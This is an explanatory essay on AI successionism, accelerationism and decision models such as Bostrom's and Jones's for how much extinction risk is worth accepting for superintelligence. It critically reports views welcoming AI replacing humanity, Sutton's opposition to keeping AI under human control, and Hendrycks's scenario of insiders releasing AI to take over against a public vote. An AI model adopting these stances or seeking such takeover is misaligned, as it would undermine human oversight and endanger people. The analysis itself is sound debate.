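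Many arguments for speeding up AI don't depend on such faith. Someone might believe that each year of delay means deaths that new medicines could have prevented, or that a less scrupulous rival will develop advanced AI first. In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted haste because he feared a nanotechnological war. All of these arguments depend on people being around to benefit. Wanting speed is therefore very weak evidence of what a person wants to happen to humanity.

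Critics associate several famous people with e/acc. Vox reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company, which aims to build highly efficient computers. Altman told Verdon on X, "you cannot outaccelerate me", which sounds like banter. Andreessen and Tan evidently like the movement, but these statements don't show that any of the three shares Verdon's indifference to biology.

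Accelerationists can support work that makes AI more reliable, because unreliable products are less useful, but they object to work that requires companies to wait.

### Machines as humanity's heirs

Successionism is decades older than e/acc. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described intelligent machines as the offspring of human minds. He cheerfully predicted that they would outgrow people, who would fade away like ageing parents. He thought little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us. He also described how a person might join these successors by transferring her mind into a machine.

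Google co-founder Larry Page is probably the most powerful person to whom critics ascribe successionism, but the evidence about him is second-hand. Max Tegmark recalled in his book *Life 3.0* that Page argued at Musk's birthday party in 2015 that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarises an essay by David A. Price for The Wall Street Journal that includes this recollection. If Tegmark remembered correctly, Page wanted this step to happen, but it is unclear from the quoted words what he thought would happen to people.

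Musk's version is more explicit. In the spring of 2026 he testified under oath in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he accuses of betraying its founding mission as a non-profit. According to *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, a Reuters report carried by Aaj TV, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Musk said Page replied that this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives" and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Roytburg adds that, according to Musk, Page had predicted that AI would bring utopia, so even in Musk's account Page expected things to go well.

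Musk testified under oath, which gives his account some weight. But he was recalling a conversation from about eleven years earlier, and the story helped his case, because he told the court that OpenAI existed as a response to Page. OpenAI's lawyers said he had "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle. Tegmark had published his recollection years before the lawsuit, which makes it more likely that Page did speak warmly of digital life, but Musk is the only source for the remark about extinction.

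Richard Sutton, by contrast, has stated his views in public many times. He is a professor at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and did much of the founding work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that succession is inevitable. First, no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, so there is no consensus about how the world should be run. Second, researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that the future belongs to AI or to people augmented by AI.

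His last step is stronger as a claim about species than about individuals, since humans dominate chimpanzees but the cleverest people seldom run countries. Campaigners for an international halt would dispute his first step, because a treaty requires governments to agree on one prohibition, not on how to run the world.

Even if succession is inevitable, it might not be good. Death is inevitable too, and few people welcome it for that reason. Sutton has other reasons for optimism. He thinks understanding intelligence would be a triumph of science. He also describes the history of the universe in four stages: dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed entities. He says we can choose whether to regard those entities as our offspring. He also considers humanity's record poor enough that he is open to change.

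Patel objected that calling AIs our offspring would not make them safe. Nazis were human, he pointed out, and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a generation of them. He suggested giving AIs sound values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to give. But Sutton also said that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this very important. This is hard to reconcile with his main argument, because if the most intelligent things inevitably gain power, a person can refuse to change her own body but has no say in who runs the world.

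Headline writers prefer a remark Sutton made to The Wall Street Journal. In Landymore's summary, he said that most species go extinct and that people might one day stop being the most interesting part of the universe. If people really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could", he went on, "I think it would be OK". Sutton was accepting a loss in a hypothetical case, not claiming that people are holding the universe back. It is still an unusual loss to accept, and he didn't say who would decide whether the condition had been met.

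In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, Sutton calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", says people should embrace it, and opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his argument that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. He would therefore reject much of what companies do to keep AI under control, whether or not succession turned out to be inevitable.

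His influence on those companies is indirect. Landymore says he doesn't make the decisions at big technology firms. He told an audience that he spends his days "in the scientific trenches" and that philosophy is a hobby, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*. But he does hold an industry post. The market researcher Daniel Faggella introduces him as a research scientist at Keen Technologies, a company working on AGI, in *Richard Sutton*, an episode of Faggella's podcast.

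Faggella wants people to create a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that they would gladly give way to it. He held a symposium on the idea at a San Francisco mansion in June 2025 and another at the New York Academy of Sciences that September. According to Vox, he told the New York audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it like a torch but may not be its best carrier. If AI could spread consciousness much further and have better experiences than any of ours, he asked, shouldn't we let it do so?

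The argument depends on many uncertain assumptions. An AI that outperformed people at everything but felt nothing would put the flame out, and scientists have no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything. Taken seriously, Faggella's position is a reason to be very careful about which AI gets built and when. A company that rushed out an uncontrollable system would risk what he says he values. He differs from most safety researchers at a later stage, when he questions their aim of keeping a worthy AI under human direction.

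Samuel attended the New York meeting on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told her it would be all right if humans didn't survive, because AI had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." He was accepting human extinction rather than wishing for it, and he is only one anonymous source. Attendance alone is even weaker evidence of such a wish. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, spoke at the symposium to argue that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him most of the room disagreed.

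People who discuss these outcomes can easily confuse wishing for them, predicting them and accepting them. Someone who expresses all three at once may not have considered which he means. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how such ideas spread, argues that the risks of AI are painful to think about, so people will be drawn to ideologies that present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable.

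### Musk and the biological bootloader

Musk's statements are the hardest to classify because they have changed. In 2014 he was predicting something he feared. He wrote that he hoped people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately becoming more probable (quoted on Quotewise). A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, loads the main operating system and hands control to it.

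He later dropped the regret. In an undated remark on organism.earth, he says, "We are the biological bootloader for AI, effectively." The site also records his view that merging with AI would be the best case. The News International's *Elon Musk* (2026) reports that by early 2026 he was writing, in a post about progress at his companies, that humans are "just" the bootloader.

In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Musk called himself very pro-human and said he wanted people to be "along for the ride". He also said it would be good for intelligence to spread into the future, ideally including human intelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, concluded that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about human survival and would be content so long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. That reading leaves out Musk's stated wish to keep people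 around, though his word "ideally" makes human survival a preference rather than a requirement.

Musk sounded more worried on the witness stand that spring. He said AI could kill everyone, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he compared it to a very clever child, whom a parent can't control once it grows up but can teach to be honest and good. In July he told The Economist that people might lose meaningful control within ten years, since it was hard to imagine a chimpanzee being in charge of humans. He put the odds of AI contributing to human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* reports that he concluded nobody can realistically stop the technology, so it is better to keep building and hope for abundance. This position is resigned acceptance, and it also suits his interests as the owner of an AI company.

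On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote on X that propagating superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres collects several reactions to the post. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called it terrifying and said that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally revealed his endgame. Dean Ball of OpenAI understood Musk to mean that people are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives a gentler reading, saying that Musk had recast his old warning while continuing to highlight the risks.

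Musk didn't say in the post whether people survive. Marcus can point out that a bootloader has nothing left to do once it has handed over control. Musk's defenders can point out that he was replying to a supporter who had mentioned his use of "SI" for superintelligence in 2014, so he may have been playing on his own old joke. His attitude has clearly changed, since he called this outcome unfortunate in 2014 and now calls it a success. Of all his statements, this one comes closest to a wish for succession. We can't tell from one sentence on social media whether he would accept human extinction as part of it, but his remarks to Patel suggest that he would prefer not to.

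In November Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed people to the singularity, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions. Musk's announcement was a claim about the present, which someone could make whether the arrival of superintelligence delighted or frightened them.

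### The dispute over the word "successionism"

Samuel defines AI successionists as people who think AI is "our rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it, even if humanity went extinct as a result. Häggström has also used the term. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term makes a much more widespread wish seem peculiar to a small group. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven linked movements, including transhumanism and singularitarianism. Torres thinks most adherents of these movements want posthumans to take over from our species.

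Torres distinguishes between displacing people and transforming them. Successionists would let separate machines displace people. Most of the other believers want people to become posthuman by uploading their minds and joining the superintelligence. Torres regards both groups as pro-extinctionists who disagree about what should come next, and cites Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as examples of the second group.

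Transhumanists answer that voluntary change is not extinction. If a woman takes a treatment that lets her live for three hundred years, nobody has died. If everyone takes it, and their distant descendants no longer resemble us, people may still never have lost anything they wanted to keep. Sutton's condition that change be voluntary reflects the same reasoning.

Torres's own paper *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025) helps to show what the two sides disagree about by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or involuntary early death. People who hold what Torres calls equivalence views think that whether extinction is bad depends only on the process. On their view, humanity's disappearance would not be bad at all if everybody freely decided not to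 have children.

On further-loss views, the state of being extinct is bad too, because it would prevent everything good that might have followed. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between 99 per cent and 100 per cent of people dying is far greater than the difference between peace and 99 per cent dying, since only the death of everyone would end humanity's future. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most reject any method that would cause suffering or cut lives short.

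Torres places transhumanists among the further-loss theorists because human extinction would prevent the posthuman future they hope for. But Torres notes that some further-loss views become pro-extinctionist if "humanity" is defined narrowly as our biological species, rather than broadly enough to include our descendants, whatever they are made of. A transhumanist who hopes that everyone will eventually upload is therefore defending humanity's future under the broad definition but advocating its extinction under the narrow one.

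The broad definition of humanity should worry transhumanists, because it could be extended so far that humanity would not count as extinct even if machines killed every living person. If uploaded people count as humanity, a successionist may ask why Moravec's mind children shouldn't count too. Sutton comes close to this argument when he says that regarding AIs as our offspring is a choice.

Torres has a different difficulty. On the equivalence view, which Torres holds, there would be nothing bad about the species disappearing if the transformation were painless and everyone freely chose it. Torres therefore has to object that real people would not choose it freely. The case for this is strong, because most people don't want to live as software or have AI run the world. Truthdig adds that the billionaires who controlled the technology might well keep it from the poor. Uploading may also fail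 to preserve the person. Torres points out that anyone could copy an uploaded mind. If both copies were you and one were destroyed, you would be both alive and dead, which makes no sense, so the upload was presumably never you. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci calls the procedure a technologically sophisticated form of suicide. That objection doesn't apply to Thiel, who wants to keep his body, but the one about access does.

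Some transhumanists say they want posthumans and ordinary people to live side by side. Torres calls this the "coexistence view" and thinks it is hopeless, because ordinary people would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources. Torres may be right, but the argument assumes that posthumans would keep only what was useful to them, and people don't generally treat their grandparents that way. Even if coexistence would fail, someone who expects it is making a mistake, perhaps a negligent one, and does not want ordinary people to be replaced.

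The case of Amodei shows how much depends on this step. Torres quotes an essay in which Amodei writes that rapid medical progress might extend human life and that people might gain the ability to increase their intelligence. Amodei also mentions digital human minds, which he says could one day help humanity overcome its physical limits but carry risks. These are somewhat hopeful predictions. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out, but infers that it would die out anyway in the future Amodei describes.

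Torres also applies the broader label to Yudkowsky, who has asked whether people as they are now might be "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. Yudkowsky is campaigning to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, while Altman runs a company that is trying to build one. The label may accurately describe the far future both men would like, but it doesn't help predict which of them will put people in danger in the next few years.

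## Why a believer might accept a risk of extinction

Two people can hope for the same superintelligent future, without either wanting a catastrophe, and still disagree about whether to build superintelligence now because they differ over whose lives to consider. Someone who thinks mainly of people alive today may want to build it quickly, since a machine that cures ageing can save only those who live to see it. Someone who cares equally about everyone who might ever live has far more to lose from extinction and very little to lose from delay.

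### The gamble for one person

Suppose a woman can expect to live another L0 years without superintelligence, and L1 years if superintelligence arrives, goes well and cures ageing. If it goes badly, which has probability p, she dies at once. Building it now gives her (1 − p) × L1 expected years and never building it gives her L0, so building is better for her whenever

p < 1 − L0/L1

If L0 is 40 and L1 is 1,000, the limit is 96%, because a 4% chance of 1,000 years is worth 40 years on average, the same as she has already.

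That calculation assumes she must choose between building now and never building. Suppose instead that the risk is 20% today and that ten years of safety research would cut it to 10%. Building now gives her 800 expected years. If she waits, with a 1% chance of dying each year, she has about a 90% chance of reaching the launch and then a 90% chance that it succeeds, which is worth 814 years. She can also expect to live nine or ten years during the wait, so the total is about 823 and waiting is slightly better. If her yearly chance of dying is 3%, the total falls to about 672 and building now is better. The two choices are equal when her yearly chance of dying is roughly 1.3%.

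A healthy 20-year-old, whose yearly chance of dying is below 0.1%, should therefore want to delay the launch of AI, while her grandfather should want it to go ahead, even if they agree about how dangerous AI is and both care only about staying alive.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran the now-closed Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, has worked this reasoning out in detail. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe either.

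He takes a "person-affecting" view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes they would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence is developed successfully, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The highest acceptable risk is then 97%. This limit depends heavily on the cure for ageing, and would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life.

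Bostrom then lets people delay the launch while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. In his model, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than the chance of dying that year multiplied by the chance that a launch would have succeeded, ignoring a tiny correction for deaths after the launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes about 5 percentage points. The average person has a 2.5% chance of dying that year and the launch would have had a 50% chance of succeeding, so the loss from waiting is only 1.25 points, and people should wait. After nine years the risk is below 20%, and another year would remove only about 2 points, slightly less than the loss from waiting, so they should launch.

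The table gives some of Bostrom's results. The delays in brackets apply to people who discount the future by 3% a year, meaning that they value a year of life less the further away it is.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None (none) | None (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
| 10% | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
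| 50% | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |

These delays correspond to very different levels of danger. Without discounting, Bostrom's equations imply that people should launch once the risk falls to about 3% if research halves it every year, but at about 69% if research reduces it by only 1% a year. In this model, pessimism about alignment research is therefore a reason to launch sooner, unless the launch is almost certain to fail. MIRI's staff reach the opposite conclusion because they think failure is close to certain and because they count more than the years that living people stand to gain.

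The 97% limit also depends on people valuing a year of life in the 34th century as much as next year. With the 3% discount, the limit in Bostrom's equations falls to about 44%. Most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. When Bostrom accounts for this reluctance, using estimates from health economics, he finds somewhat longer delays but the same general pattern.

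In a more elaborate version, safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. Bostrom expects the fastest progress to last weeks or months, followed by about a year of further good progress and then diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, it is often best to hurry towards AGI and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal danger, the best policy is to launch sooner when the system keeps passing and later when it keeps failing, rather than on a fixed date.

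A developer could easily follow only the first half of that advice. Bostrom says that the leading company is only a few months ahead, and that a voluntary pause ends when a competitor catches up. A company that races to AGI expecting to pause there may find that it can't, and it will also have given up the extra years of safety research that a slower approach would have allowed. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, considers the paper a case for accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. That label fits the advice to reach AGI quickly, but not the advice to pause there. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

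Two of the paper's assumptions favour an early launch. The first is that failure means death and nothing worse. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that an AI aligned only with the powerful might leave everyone else in inescapable servitude. If failure were as bad as 1,000 years of life are good, the 96% limit in the simple example would fall to 48%. The second assumption is that ordinary medicine won't achieve much in the meantime. Bostrom tests this one and says that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without AGI, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when the risk would be minimal. Someone who hopes to live for centuries could sensibly fund longevity research and ask AI companies to wait.

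Even on Bostrom's assumptions, no launch date suits everyone. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner than those who are comfortable and secure, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore move faster. Developers' interests also differ from everyone else's, since Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain a disproportionate share of profit and glory. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) calculated that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. For example, a technique that cuts the risk from 60% to 30% might persuade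 a selfish developer to launch when everyone else would still be better off waiting.

### Wealth and long life in Jones's model

Believers in the singularity often promise enormous wealth as well as health. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) models how much extinction risk people should accept for each. He later published the model in *American Economic Review: Insights* (Jones, 2024).

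In Jones's simpler model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of ending the world for each year that people use it. Jones says these risk figures are "completely made up". A typical American consumes about $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much. Running the AI for another year permanently raises consumption by 10%, but a 1% chance of losing lives worth six times consumption is equivalent to giving up 6% of consumption. On these numbers the gain exceeds the loss, so people should run the AI. If the yearly risk were 2%, the loss would be 12% and they should never switch it on.

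As people get richer, they value their lives more highly relative to further consumption, and they should stop running the AI when the ratio reaches ten. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich she is. People should then run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When gamma is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and people should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

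Jones's other version has a single gamble at the start, after which AI delivers either 10% growth or an economic singularity, in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. AI might also cut mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in each case.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
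|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

If gamma is 2 or 3, as Jones thinks more plausible, even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble, because there is a limit to how much wealth can improve a life. Longer life justifies a much larger gamble, because death from disease and death from AI are the same kind of loss. On these figures, a believer who expects superintelligence to make everyone rich but not to extend their lives therefore has little reason to accept the 10 to 25 per cent risk that some AI leaders have named.

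Rich people should be especially reluctant to risk extinction for more wealth. With gamma at 2, Jones's formula implies that someone who consumes ten times the American average values a year of life at about 69 times her annual consumption. She should refuse 10% growth if it carries a yearly extinction risk above about 0.15%. If billionaires accept much larger risks, they probably want something other than more to spend, such as longer lives, power, a place in history or the singularity itself. Or they may think the risk is smaller than they have said, or that it will exist whatever they do.

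### Counting everyone who might ever live

On an impartial view, future people matter as much as living ones. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) begins by arguing for haste. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars, and that an advanced civilisation could draw 10^42 computer operations a second from each. Simulating a human brain might take 10^17 operations a second. Civilisation could then support about 10^38 human lives at a time, and each century of delay in colonising the supercluster loses roughly that many potential lives. If only biological humans count, each second of delay still loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

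Bostrom argues that total utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, should choose safety over speed when the two conflict, even though their goal seems to justify speeding up technology at almost any risk. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a minute fraction of what is possible, whereas extinction wastes all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because 1% of a billion years is 10 million.

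Bostrom, with the same hopes for the future, has argued both for patience on a cosmic scale and for launching superintelligence within a few years. This isn't simply a change of mind, because *Astronomical Waste* already said that someone who counts only existing people (a person-affecting view) would have to care about speed too, since those people might die of old age before they could benefit. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he had also planned to cover the impartial view but left it out because the text was already so long. He told readers on LessWrong that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, and wouldn't endorse it all things considered.

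The impartial argument doesn't support every kind of delay. Bostrom also counts a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies. Suppose a pause would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point but had a 2% chance of becoming a permanent ban. If a permanent ban would forfeit nearly all of that potential, the pause would be the worse choice on the impartial view. This gives even cautious singularitarians a reason to dread a permanent ban.

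In Jones's singularity case, with gamma at 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't extend life, as Bostrom's argument would suggest. If AI halves mortality, however, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. This seems to contradict Bostrom, but the people in Jones's model can only adopt AI or reject it forever. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower, and Bostrom's 10 million years are an argument for waiting. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends Jones's model to include pauses. A correction in August 2025 fixed a coding error, after which pausing was optimal in some cases where it had not been in the original results.

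### Treating AI as a full heir

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom defined an existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", a phrase that can include machines. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay hostile to utilitarianism, his institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", which threatens all such life, from "hx-risk", which threatens only humans. A future in which people die out and blissful machines fill the galaxies would count as a disaster under hx-risk, but hardly under x-risk.

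Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI destroys humanity, and that in half of those cases it builds a civilisation as good as any that people could have built. Someone who counts only human descendants would put the chance of losing the future at 20%, while someone who counts the machines as full heirs would put it at 10%. If the second person were certain that any AI which replaced us would flourish, the only loss they would see is the deaths of the people alive at the time, a tiny fraction of all the lives at stake. Safety work would then have almost no value to them, and Bostrom's original argument for haste would apply again.

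But believers would have to be extraordinarily certain that the machines replacing humanity would turn out well. On Bostrom's scale, a ten-year delay loses about one hundred-millionth of the future. If that delay cut the chance of human extinction from 20% to 10%, it would be worthwhile unless the chance of a bad replacement was below about one in ten million. Nobody can be that sure that an AI which escaped its makers' control would have good aims or feel anything at all, so even an impartial person who would happily leave the universe to machines has a very strong reason not to rush.

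Counting machines as humanity's heirs mostly changes what a cautious person would try to protect. A project might raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point and the chance of a flourishing machine civilisation by two. Someone who values humans and machines strictly by their wellbeing should support that project, though almost everyone else would be appalled by it.

### Hendrycks's argument about an insider threat

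That last possibility worries critics of utilitarianism. Readers attribute an essay published in AI Frontiers on 9 September 2026 to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. He argues that utilitarians inside AI companies are an insider threat to humanity and more dangerous than accelerationists.

Hendrycks starts from total utilitarianism, whose adherents want the greatest possible sum of pleasure minus suffering, whatever species feels it. If machines could turn electricity into far more happiness than people can, utilitarians should want the machines to have the resources. Philosophers call such a being a utility monster and have long used it as an objection to utilitarianism. Hendrycks quotes a paper in which Bostrom and Carl Shulman call it a "super-beneficiary" instead. He says they suggest a compromise in which machines receive 99.99% of resources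 and people keep 0.01%. He takes this as a sign of what utilitarians would choose if they couldn't have both machines and people.

This is a fair account of what total utilitarianism implies under those conditions. But a utilitarian who doubts that machines can feel anything, or fears that they would mostly suffer, would have good reason to keep people in charge. The compromise would also leave people with plenty, since 0.01% of a galaxy's resources would be vastly more than they have now.

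Hendrycks next claims that many influential people in AI companies hold such views. His evidence is mainly their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Dario Amodei, for example, shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organisations and now works at Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Hendrycks says that effective altruists also lead alignment work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and he cites Andrew Critch's estimates of how many AI professionals would accept human extinction. Friendships and marriages don't show what anyone believes about total utilitarianism, however, and many effective altruists work to prevent human extinction.

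The most important part of the argument doesn't require anybody to want extinction. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse it. He imagines the public voting to limit AI's power and keep humans in control. Utilitarians who thought machines with good values would govern better might consider this a terrible waste and release such machines to take over, accepting some risk of human extinction.

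A person who did that would be seizing power on purpose and would probably be reckless about extinction. The fear is coherent, but Hendrycks infers the conduct from a theory and doesn't report that anyone in a company has planned it. He does cite two writers associated with the think tank Forethought. Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", and Tom Davidson has written that a takeover by humans might be worse than a takeover by AI. Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy. Neither example shows that an employee would defy a vote.

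It is also hard to predict conduct from a moral theory because few people accept everything the theory implies. Hendrycks notes that some utilitarians would shy away from the most extreme conclusions. Those who do follow the theory have a stronger reason for patience than almost anyone else, because Bostrom argues that, on utilitarian grounds, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. A utilitarian who helped an AI of uncertain character seize power would therefore be making a mistake by her own standards.

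Some effective altruists reply that Hendrycks assumes impartiality is wrong because he dislikes where it leads. Impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, and they would have disliked that too. Hendrycks proposes an alternative called Eigenism, which weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. That explains why parents may favour their own children, but it could also excuse caring less about foreigners or strangers, which many critics would find just as hard to accept. Hendrycks can still argue, without refuting utilitarianism, that a few employees shouldn't be able to stake everyone's life on a moral view that most of the public rejects, even if that view is true.

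### Consent

A patient who chooses risky surgery risks her own life, but AI developers, Häggström objects, don't ask the people they put at risk. This objection applies to every calculation so far, including the selfish one. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader objected that Bostrom's comparison leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a utilitarian planner decide whether and when to operate. People want things that life expectancy doesn't measure, such as happy lives for their children, the continuation of the world, and a world they can understand. Another reader pointed out that many people find biological immortality repellent.

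Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He thought concern for children favours a later launch and concern for ageing parents an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He defended studying one strand of ethics at a time, and argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people.

His reply addresses what people want but not who may decide for them. The models add up everyone's years of life without accounting for who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom could also represent the expected share of humanity that dies in the launch. A launch certain to kill half the population and save the other half would then count the same as one with an even chance of killing everyone. Jones admits that his model also treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of a tenth of the population,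 and that many people instinctively see the two as different.

Someone who wants to build superintelligence quickly can answer that nobody consented to delay either. If others insist on waiting, an 80-year-old whom superintelligence would have saved will die, and the loss is just as final for her. Requiring every person's consent would prevent anyone from either launching superintelligence or banning it, so it is too strict a test for any AI policy.

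However, most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, which is why a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even to save several others. Where unanimous agreement is impossible, people usually accept decisions by elected governments that they can argue with and replace. A company's founder has no such authority. He may be right that a 20% risk is worth taking for him, given his age and hopes, but he also imposes it on a 20-year-old who would rather wait.

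## The argument that ideology drives the leading companies

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the leading AI companies inherited this willingness to gamble from a movement. The online journal First Monday published the paper in April 2024. Gebru founded DAIR, a research institute that introduces the paper on a web page of the same name.

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists want intelligence to spread through the universe. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, whose members try to reason better. Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is among the most important things people can do now.

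According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary with the same title, Gebru and Torres read the writings of prominent advocates of AGI, press investigations into who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. The seven movements share people, money and ideas.
2. Those people, that money and those ideas shaped the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.
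3. AGI has such a vague definition that it would be a strange goal for a business, unless the people in charge expected it to bring utopia.
4. People who expect utopia find present harms and large future risks acceptable.

They don't number these premises, and they phrase the third as a question. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety, and ask why so many researchers treat building one as an unquestioned goal.

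They conclude that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI. Jaiswal quotes their qualification that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews", so an engineer who has never heard of cosmism doesn't disprove their conclusion. Nor does the conclusion imply that companies want a catastrophe. Founders who accept a risk of disaster in pursuit of utopia would be reckless if the risk is unjustified, but they wouldn't be trying to cause harm.

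### Shared people, money and ideas

Some people belong to several of the movements. In the transcript of a public conversation, published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres present Nick Bostrom as a link between the movements. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and longtermists later built on his *Astronomical Waste*.

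The money is harder to interpret, because the funders' combined spending can't show what any one of them was paying for. Jaiswal reports that the paper names eight current or former billionaires, including Musk, Altman, Thiel, Andreessen, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, and says they have together put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. But much of Moskovitz's giving pays for malaria nets and other health programmes in poor countries. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, signed a 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems. In the same year Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths and amounted to a form of murder.

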